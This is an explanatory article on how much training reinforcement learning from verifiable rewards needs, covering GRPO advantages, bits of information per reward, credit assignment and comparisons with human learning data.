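# How much training reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs compared with human learning, and whether diverse environments can replace data

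## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works, and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts the tasks, and a training algorithm then makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers use RLVR to improve models at long chains of reasoning, programming and operating other software.

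Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards takes a great deal of practice. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model generates "hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task" (a rollout is one complete attempt), according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Published figures are mostly lower. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a widely copied training algorithm, reports 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16. Still, 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, repeated over 10,400 training steps, comes to about 5.3 million attempts. People need repetition too, but on a smaller scale. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, pupils' accuracy on a given pitch rose from 0.656 at the first practice to 0.727 at the thirtieth, with most of the gain in the first ten.

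This contrast raises the questions of why the method needs so many examples and whether variety can replace quantity. Training on broad text gave models common-sense knowledge that nobody taught them item by item. Some developers hope that training across many different environments will similarly give models a general ability to act, so that each new skill takes less practice.

### One training step

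RLVR starts from a base model, which has already learned a lot in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and reinforcement learning raised that to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the base model's ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions. Reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones, so it needs a model that produces a correct solution at least some of the time.

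One step of training then goes as follows, with the settings of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone:

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, here 32 questions.
2. The model generates a group of rollouts for each task, here 16. Because the model samples its tokens at random, the attempts differ. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and to twice that late in training.
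3. A checker scores every rollout. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; for a programming problem it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group.
5. It changes the model's weights so that the tokens of better-than-average rollouts become more probable and those of worse-than-average rollouts less probable.

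The usual algorithm for steps 4 and 5 is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that most models with public weights train with some variant of it. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average instead. An attempt is compared only with others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and this is one reason to generate many attempts at the same task.

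For a group of *G* rollouts whose rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero because the two large positive values balance the six smaller negative ones. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

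Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a successful rollout of 10,000 tokens contains a long blind alley before the right idea, training reinforces the blind alley along with the idea, and only averaging over many rollouts separates the two. (How many bits of information one such reward can carry is a matter for theory.)

The weight change itself maximises an objective which, in the form that DeepSeek used for R1, reads

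$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of rollout *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ for a rollout with a positive advantage raises the objective, but clipping removes any further benefit once ρᵢ exceeds 1 + ε. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Clipping and this penalty keep each step small, which protects the model from large changes after a lucky batch but also means that training takes many steps.

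If all 8 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero if all 8 succeed. Apart from the drift penalty, such a group doesn't change the weights, however much computing it took to produce. The chance of a mixed group depends on the pass rate, the share of rollouts on a task that succeed. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 8 contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. This is why suppliers of training tasks care so much about difficulty. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

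### Tasks, environments and harnesses

A task is one problem or assignment that the model receives during training. An environment is the setting that supplies tasks, responds to the model's actions and computes the reward. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a tuple *E* = (*I*, *P*, *R*) of an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. The generator and verifier are ordinary programs. In the paper's sorting environment, the template contains an instruction to put a given array of numbers into ascending order. The generator picks the array's length and numbers, with a difficulty setting that controls the length, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. One such environment can produce unlimited tasks, so the number of environments is almost no guide to the number of tasks.

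The number of tasks per environment varies. Barber and Denain describe a copy of a spreadsheet program as an environment that might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one, such as fixing a single bug in a repository. They add that people in the industry distinguish "environment" from "task" in different ways.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment more strictly, as an executable set of rules that determines which actions exist, how the world changes in response, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting state and a success check within those rules. New goals under the same rules therefore count as new tasks, and an environment is new only if its rules differ in a way the agent could detect. Sorting an array and solving a Sudoku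 are two environments in *RLVE*, but under the stricter definition they look more like two families of tasks, since in both the model reads a text, writes a text and receives a score. A claim that training on "more environments" helps can therefore refer to more sets of rules or only to more kinds of task.

The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context (the text it currently has as input) and carries out its actions. In the bug-fixing case, the repository and its tests belong to the environment, while the harness turns the model's output into a command, runs it and returns the result. Some writers count the harness as part of the environment, as Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* does. The distinction matters because a model can fail in an unfamiliar harness at a task it would otherwise complete.

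### The unit of experience

Sample efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The definition is empty until someone names the unit, and writers on the subject use at least five:

- tasks, each counted once however often the model attempts it;
- rollouts;
- tokens;
- environment steps, meaning single actions to which the environment responds;
- hours of human work, meaning the time a person would need for the same tasks.

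A hypothetical example shows how much the comparison between human and model training depends on what counts as a sample. Suppose an office trainee practises 500 spreadsheet exercises, each of them twice. Each attempt takes six minutes and 50 actions, and the trainee reads and types about 1,000 tokens. A model goes through 10,000 exercises twice, with 16 rollouts per exercise on each pass. Each rollout takes 25 tool calls and 20,000 tokens. Both end with the same score on exercises neither has seen.

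| Unit | Model | Trainee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work (for the model, each exercise once) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Environment steps | 8 million | 50,000 | 160 |
| Rollouts or attempts | 320,000 | 1,000 | 320 |
| Tokens | 6.4 billion | 1 million | 6,400 |

The same run is 10 times or 6,400 times less efficient than the trainee, depending on what counts as a sample. The larger figure, which counts tokens, is also the least stable. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the average transcript on frontier training tasks at about 100,000 tokens, which would raise the ratio to 32,000. The token count also includes the model's reasoning but not the trainee's silent thinking.

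A rollout is only roughly comparable to a human attempt. The model produces all 16 rollouts of a group before any weights change, so none of them benefits from the others, whereas the trainee's second attempt builds on the first. If the model updates after every 32 exercises, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, the whole run contains 625 updates. That is fewer than the trainee's 1,000 attempts, but each update draws on 512 rollouts.

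Samples are harder to count in a real run than in an invented example. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) measures training in hours of human work and says DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. DeepSeek's own table lists roughly 80,000 reasoning prompts, of which 26,000 are maths. At five minutes each, all 80,000 would take about nine months. The larger figure may come from the 600,000 or so reasoning samples that DeepSeek collected for a later stage of supervised training. DeepSeek's own numbers are not fully consistent either. It reports 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps and describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. At least for this run, the number of rollouts is more certain than the number of tasks.

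Studies of human training tend to report attempts and hours. In *Cost of simulation-based mastery learning for abdominal ultrasound*, 21 of 24 trainees reached a fixed standard on a simulator, after a median of seven attempts and 2 hours 38 minutes. Seven attempts is very few by the standards of RLVR, but the trainees were adults in their twenties who could draw on everything they had learned before, as a base model draws on its pretraining. A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before the first attempt, and any ratio that counts only from the first attempt leaves out the priors of both the human and the model.

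### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

A method can use few samples and still need a lot of compute. Compute efficiency is the skill a learner gains for a given amount of calculation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and it can rank methods in the opposite order from sample efficiency. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 rollouts per question with 5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model learned more from each question with 64 rollouts, but it reached comparable performance with 5 using a fraction of the compute. The gap narrowed as training went on.

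Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the trade-off more systematically, in experiments that took about 120,000 hours of GPU time. They define the sampling budget as *C* = *B* × *n* × *M*, where *B* is the number of problems per batch, *n* is the number of rollouts per problem, and *M* is the number of updates. They count rollouts because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate. The best *n* rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, 512 rollouts per problem remained the best choice at large budgets, even when they tried 2,048. On harder problems, the best *n* levelled off sooner. The podcast essay's "hundreds to thousands" could therefore describe a large run, but its upper end is higher than these experiments found useful.

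Much of the apparent waste comes from the choice to use each rollout only once. In the typical setup, as *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes it, the model generates fresh rollouts for every training step and never reuses them. One reason is that rollouts become less useful as the model changes. When the DeepSeekMath team trained on correct solutions, those sampled from the current model worked about as well as those from the original model at first, but clearly better later, once the two models had drifted apart. Old rollouts still have some value. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) stored and reused selected rollouts when training a 4-billion-parameter model. At equal training compute, average accuracy was a modest 0.75 percentage points higher than without replay, with 86% as many prompts. Simpler replay schemes in the same paper gave no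 consistent gain. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) instead reduces the number of environment steps by having the model reread its recorded experience as input, a form of in-context learning, and then training it on the better decisions it makes with that experience in view.

Developers pursue different kinds of efficiency depending on what is scarce. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that generating rollouts takes most of the compute used in training. For a maths problem that costs next to nothing to write, compute is nearly the whole expense, but for elaborate tasks it may not be. Erdil and his co-authors, whose company sells such tasks, estimated the compute for one task in one run at $480, from 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. They took the 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but that paper gives 16, which lowers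 the estimate to $120. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of building a task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a task can cost more than the compute for all the attempts at it in one run, so a method that learns more from each task would be worth having even if it used more compute.

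## Theory: how much a model can learn from one reward

A pass/fail reward gives a model a single yes-or-no result for an answer that may be 10,000 tokens long. In pretraining, the model would have received a correction on every one of those tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this difference limits reinforcement learning. He estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model between a thousandth and a millionth of the information that an hour of pretraining does. If he is right, RLVR needs many rollouts because each one provides so little information.

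### Bits per token and bits per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event with probability *p* yields −log₂ *p* bits when it happens, so less likely events give more information. Language models choose among some 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Identifying one of them takes about 16 bits, which Ord treats as the most a model can learn from one token of pretraining text. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. He puts it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

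A pass/fail reward yields at most one bit on average. At a pass rate of *p*, the average is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 1%, a success yields 6.6 bits of information but occurs only once in a hundred rollouts on average, while each failure yields about 0.014 bits. The average information per rollout, called the entropy, is therefore 0.081 bits. It reaches its maximum of one bit at a pass rate of 50%.

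How much a model can learn from a given amount of compute then depends on two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A sample is one token in pretraining but a whole rollout in RLVR, so with rollouts of 10,000 tokens the first factor is about 10,000 times smaller for RLVR, assuming that a token takes the same compute to process in both. This assumption favours RLVR, since hardware generates text more slowly than it reads it. The table combines the two factors, using 3 bits per token for pretraining. Its last column gives the chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains both successes and failures.

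| Pass rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Pretraining bits per RLVR bit, for equal tokens | Chance of a mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 370,000 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 20 million | 0.08% |

Longer rollouts provide less information per token. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded about half the time on research-engineering tasks that take people an hour and a half, with a budget of about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that an attempt at such a task takes a million tokens of output, which would mean less than one bit of information per million tokens.

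An easy mistake with these formulas is to compare −log₂ *p*, the surprise of one particular right answer, with *H*(*p*), which averages over success and failure. That comparison makes reinforcement learning appear to yield more information than supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer, once the pass rate exceeds 50%. A fair comparison averages both. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, all accurate. Seeing the right answer yields 1.85 bits on average. Guessing with those probabilities and being told only "right" or "wrong" yields 0.84 bits. Guessing would not yield more than seeing the answer under any other probabilities.

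*H*(*p*) already accounts for the rarity of success, so it is also a mistake to count rarity separately. Rarity does add noise. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 60% of batches of 512 rollouts contain no success, and then a batch with one or two successes produces a sudden large update.

A guessing game shows how much the pass rate matters. Someone looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average. With "higher" or "lower" they need about 10. Either kind of feedback can carry up to one bit, but "wrong" is almost certain at the start and so gives almost no information, while "higher" rules out half the numbers. A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 small training runs in which models memorised a random number. The results agreed with the prediction that supervised learning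 needs the same number of episodes whatever the range, while pass/fail learning needs more as the range grows. This experiment checks the arithmetic in a case built to fit it, and is weak evidence about language models that start with a great deal of knowledge.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts provides no learning signal if all of them succeed or all fail. For a group of *G* rollouts with pass rate *p*, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a pass rate of 0.1% and a group size of 8, about one group in 125 is mixed. The model therefore generates about 1,000 rollouts, on average, for each group that changes its weights, or ten million tokens if each rollout is 10,000 tokens long. The same number is needed at a pass rate of 99.9%, which matters to developers trying to make a model reliable at a task it already nearly always completes.

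*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on such tasks alone, using 190 competition maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished, and the remaining updates came mainly from the penalty for drifting from the original model. This outcome follows from the formula, but it confirms that nothing else in the procedure makes up for the missing signal.

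The signal weakens gradually as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of the update from one group, leaving out the drift penalty, cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the rollouts succeed. At a pass rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about a fifth of its maximum, while the entropy is about a twelfth of its own. As tasks get harder, the information in the rewards therefore shrinks faster than the size of the update, because rare successes get large advantages.

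According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a task with no correct rollout contributes nothing to training under four algorithms, including the paper's own, which gives harder tasks more weight. The new method did keep more tasks producing at least one correct rollout as training went on. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training checkpoints and found that those where a higher share of tasks had no correct rollout tended to have lower relative performance (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation doesn't show how much those tasks held training back, because a weaker model also fails more tasks.

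This is why the base model must already succeed sometimes. A model with random weights that has to produce one particular token out of 100,000 would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of producing it at least once, while a single line of training text would show it the token. If the answer is ten tokens long, the chance of guessing it falls to 1 in 10⁵⁰. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. At a pass rate of 2–3%, each rollout yields about 0.14 to 0.19 bits.

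Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this requirement precise. They define the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π\* is the best model that training could reach, given a penalty for drift, and π_ref is the base model. If the best model would give a certain proof with probability 50% and the base model gives it with probability 0.05%, the coefficient is at least 1,000. Roughly, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. For the simple class of models they study, they prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling needs at least about that many samples, up to a ceiling set by the size of the drift penalty.

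The lower bound applies to computation. An algorithm could in principle need much less reward data by generating many candidates and submitting only the most informative ones for checking. For a standard method that samples and waits for success, the bound applies to reward data as well. Foster and colleagues' result therefore allows for RLVR to need fewer checked attempts, though a model with poor coverage would still need a lot of compute.

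Coverage shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 10 steps about 35% of the time and 100 steps about 0.003% of the time. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that standard RLVR, applied directly to long problems, needs more training when the base model's coverage at full length is lower. A curriculum that first trains on short blocks avoids this dependence, provided that each block of a long problem is itself a short problem of the same kind. Adding a long column of figures has that structure, but much office work doesn't.

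### Which step earned the reward

Even a full bit of information from a reward is hard to use when the reward covers thousands of tokens. *InT* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining how individual steps contribute to the final outcome. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this problem the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and says it gets worse as attempts become more complex.

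Suppose a model makes 100 two-way choices on each attempt, picking each option equally often, and only one of the choices affects the result. The model succeeds 60% of the time when it makes that choice well and 40% of the time otherwise. After about 100 attempts, this difference in success rate reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. But by then, four or five of the 99 irrelevant choices will appear to matter as much by chance. More attempts will distinguish them from the choice that matters, but until then training reinforces some choices that have no effect.

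People can often tell which step caused a failure. A cook whose sauce splits usually notices when it happened and changes that step the next time. The basic algorithm would make everything the cook did that evening less likely, including buying the ingredients. A model can also identify a mistake in writing during a rollout, but the algorithm doesn't use that text to determine which tokens to penalize.

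In theory, how much more data a learner needs without step-by-step feedback depends on the setting. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in some problems a learner that sees only outcomes needs exponentially more attempts than one that gets feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a milder result for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises their theorem, outcome feedback increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, provided the records cover the relevant situations well. A polynomial factor can still be large. For example, a ratio equal to the square of the number of steps is 10,000 for 100 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself derives a ratio of about *n*/ln *n* for learning to check chains of *n* steps, or 6.7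 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. None of these results applies directly to a large model in RLVR, where hard tasks lack good coverage.

Richer feedback raises the limit on how much a model can learn from it. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 bits, and a written comment of 1,024 tokens up to about 17,600 bits. A model may learn far less than this, and Ord doubts that it could extract more than a few useful bits even from a finely graded score.

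### How little a training run has to store

John Schulman, one of the inventors of proximal policy optimisation, came to a similar count from a practical question: how much of a model needs to change during reinforcement learning? In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), he writes the update from one rollout as the product of a direction and a size. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the rollout more likely, and the size is the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the reward. So if *G* is the update, *R* the unknown rule that assigns rewards and *A* the advantage, then, given everything that came before,

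$$I(G;R) \le H(A)$$

where *I* is the information that the update carries about the rule. An update to a large model consists of billions of numbers, but multiplying them all by one pass/fail result doesn't add information about what the checker wants. If the base model never earns a reward, *H*(*A*) is zero and it learns nothing. The limit applies to this family of algorithms. One that also learned to predict how the environment responds to its actions could gain more from each rollout.

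Schulman's run on competition maths used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At no more than one bit per rollout, its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits, about 660 kilobytes. Schulman predicted that a small LoRA adapter could hold all of this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The smallest LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. On two sets of maths problems, training this adapter worked as well as training the whole model, and a larger experiment with a Qwen model gave a similar result. When Thinking Machines used supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind training the whole model.

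The contrast fits the bit count well, but it doesn't measure how many bits the models absorbed, since a small adapter would also suffice if each rollout conveyed a hundredth of a bit. The same article gives a reason to lower the figure for pretraining. Ord checked his 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. A model that size could store 3 bits per token only if nearly every bit of every parameter held something it had learned. Earlier experiments that Schulman cites found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times what a 10,000-token rollout can supply per token.

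Counting the possible patterns of reward suggests that new tasks yield more information than repeated attempts at old ones. Suppose a maths problem has one right answer and 32 rollouts produce *M* different answers. At most one of these is right, so there are only *M* + 1 possible patterns of reward, and the group yields at most log₂(*M* + 1) bits about the answer. If all 32 answers differ, that is about 5 bits, which reduces Schulman's 320,000 bits to about 50,000. If he had used the same 320,000 rollouts on 320 problems, with 1,000 attempts at each, the maximum would have been about 3,200 bits.

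The count covers only information about the right answers. Repeated attempts also reveal how often the model's own lines of reasoning succeed, which cannot simply be read off its weights. Reinforcement learning produced Go programs that play far better than any human, even though a program that plays against itself learns nothing beyond the rules in this strict sense, because the rules fit on a page and determine who wins every finished game.

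### Why a few bits can be enough

RLVR can work quickly, which would be very surprising if a bit of reward were worth no more than a bit of pretraining. One reply to the bit count is that most pretraining bits concern details such as the wording of somebody's comment on a website, whereas every reward concerns success at the task. If a base model already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem, picking out the best takes only 10 bits. Ord himself acknowledges that the value of a bit depends on what it is about.

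Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this reply in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level word problems while letting only 13 numbers (26 bytes) change. These numbers adjusted fixed combinations of directions already present in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83%. The reinforcement learning run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, and the change that produced the gain takes up 208 bits.

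Morris and colleagues explain the difference much as the reply does. A written solution mixes what matters with accidents of style, and the model cannot tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, the accidental features vary between rollouts and cancel out, while the features that lead to success are consistently rewarded. However, the comparison changed the source of the solutions as well as the training method. The supervised model learned from solutions that others had written, while the reinforced model learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own output might behave differently.

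The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another part of the paper, with a different training set-up, the same model scores 88.2% on these word problems before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Some of the 15-point rise may therefore reflect how the model presented its answers. The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge and mainly changed its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were in maths.

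Supporters of the reply say RLVR can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, and near-mastery of a task in hundreds or thousands. But an update may contain hundreds of rollouts. Ten updates with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's settings would use 5,120 rollouts, which could carry thousands of bits. Quick early progress is consistent with the bit count if the base model needs only a small change.

Another argument for the reply is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. Even if this holds generally, it isn't evidence against the bit count. The model wrote those rollouts itself, so selecting them adds only the information about which ones passed. Each rollout therefore provides the same number of new bits as in reinforcement learning, and this kind of fine-tuning discards the failures.

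The reply also proposes an explanation for why targeted bits act so fast. On this view, countless unrelated predictions in pretraining move the weights about at random, which prevents the model from making the fine adjustments a particular task requires, and a reward tied to the task removes most of that noise. Models do improve suddenly when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, which also steadies the weights. But this is only an analogy, and testing the explanation would require measuring the noise in both kinds of training on the same task. The explanation also understates the noise in the reward, since a lucky guess earns as much as a sound proof and credit assignment adds more noise.

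Both the reply and the bit count imply that teaching a language from scratch through pass/fail rewards alone would be hopeless, because the learner needs an enormous number of bits and almost never succeeds at first. Early game-playing programs faced a smaller version of this problem. They took vast amounts of play to learn Atari games that people pick up in minutes because they already know how to see, move and pursue a goal. A language model also starts RLVR with most of what it needs, so a lack of prior knowledge can't fully explain why it takes thousands of rollouts when a person takes a few attempts.

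Ord's own hypothesis is that RLVR succeeds because the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth. Pretraining improved models at thousands of subjects that developers had no particular interest in, while reinforcement learning covers the tasks that developers choose. He points to DeepMind's Atari programs, which became superhuman at single games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the number of bits.

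Learning may also be narrow because a trick suited to one type of problem earns the same reward as a more general method if both pass the test. Training reinforces whichever the model tries more often, which will usually be the trick. However, a single bit could help with almost any task if it favours a general habit, such as checking one's work before finishing, rather than a formula that applies only to certain problems.

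## Lifetime comparisons: how much data people and models receive

In pretraining, a model processes far more text than a person hears and reads while growing up. Dwarkesh Patel compares the two amounts in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, published in June 2026. He assumes that people take in about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words}$$

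Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. The ratio is smaller by his own figures, since 10 trillion tokens is about 48,000 times 210 million words, and 100 trillion is about 480,000 times. Among open models, DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, which are about 70,000 and 190,000 times the human figure. Because an English word averages slightly more than one token, all these ratios should be about a quarter lower.

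The human figure is also uncertain. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) estimate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that a child is exposed to about 50 million words by age five, close to the 58 million that Patel's rate implies. But recordings of children under four suggest only a few million adult words a year, which would make the ratio two or three times larger.

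Even an exact ratio of inputs wouldn't measure relative sample efficiency, because the two learners don't reach the same level of skill. A frontier model can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can do. If only 1% of the model's training text were relevant to what a typical 18-year-old knows, the ratio for that knowledge would be 100 times smaller. Nobody has measured that share, and the 18-year-old also has abilities that the model lacks.

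Patel's comparison with driving has a similar problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training data, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more. He doesn't give a unit. In hours, 16 years awake is about 93,000. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

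| | Hours driven | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, public roads | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla, customer fleet | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |

Patel's claim fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company's mileage shows how much driving its software needed in order to learn, because the cars covered many of those miles after they could already drive, and the companies may never have trained on much of the recorded data.

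### What evolution could have supplied

One objection to lifetime comparisons is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each letter, being one of four, takes 2 bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough estimate for the frontier, needs 5 terabytes even at one byte per parameter, or nearly 7,000 times as much.

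This rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a model's weights, but not an inherited ability to learn quickly. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, and the genome has ample room for something similar. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good "loss functions", meaning what the brain tries to predict or achieve. Hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity are obvious candidates. Artificial curiosity has helped game-playing programs. DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, though it needed far more practice than a person does.

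A small amount of built-in structure can also save language models some data. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial patterns before any text. In one experiment, the patterns came from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple local rules. After training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, models learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with ten times as much web text instead helped less. The patterns contain no words or facts, so the benefit presumably came from practice at working out a hidden rule from context. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats the technique as one answer to a shortage of text. The saving is useful to developers but closes very little of a 50,000-fold gap.

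Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pretraining and reinforcement learning both fall somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Models start from random weights, whereas a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, no human stage matches pretraining, and dividing a model's tokens by a child's words compares two different processes. Amodei accepts that the difference in sample efficiency is real and says he can't fully explain it.

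His comparison works better for how much experience learning takes than for what is learned. Evolution tested an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so the total experience behind a human brain may exceed that behind any model. But humans could inherit only what fit in 750 megabytes of DNA. Pretraining has no such bottleneck, so a model can keep many detailed facts that evolution could never have passed on.

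### How much the senses add

A count of words leaves out the rest of what children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including all sensory experience would bring the total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Models would still receive roughly 1,000 times more.

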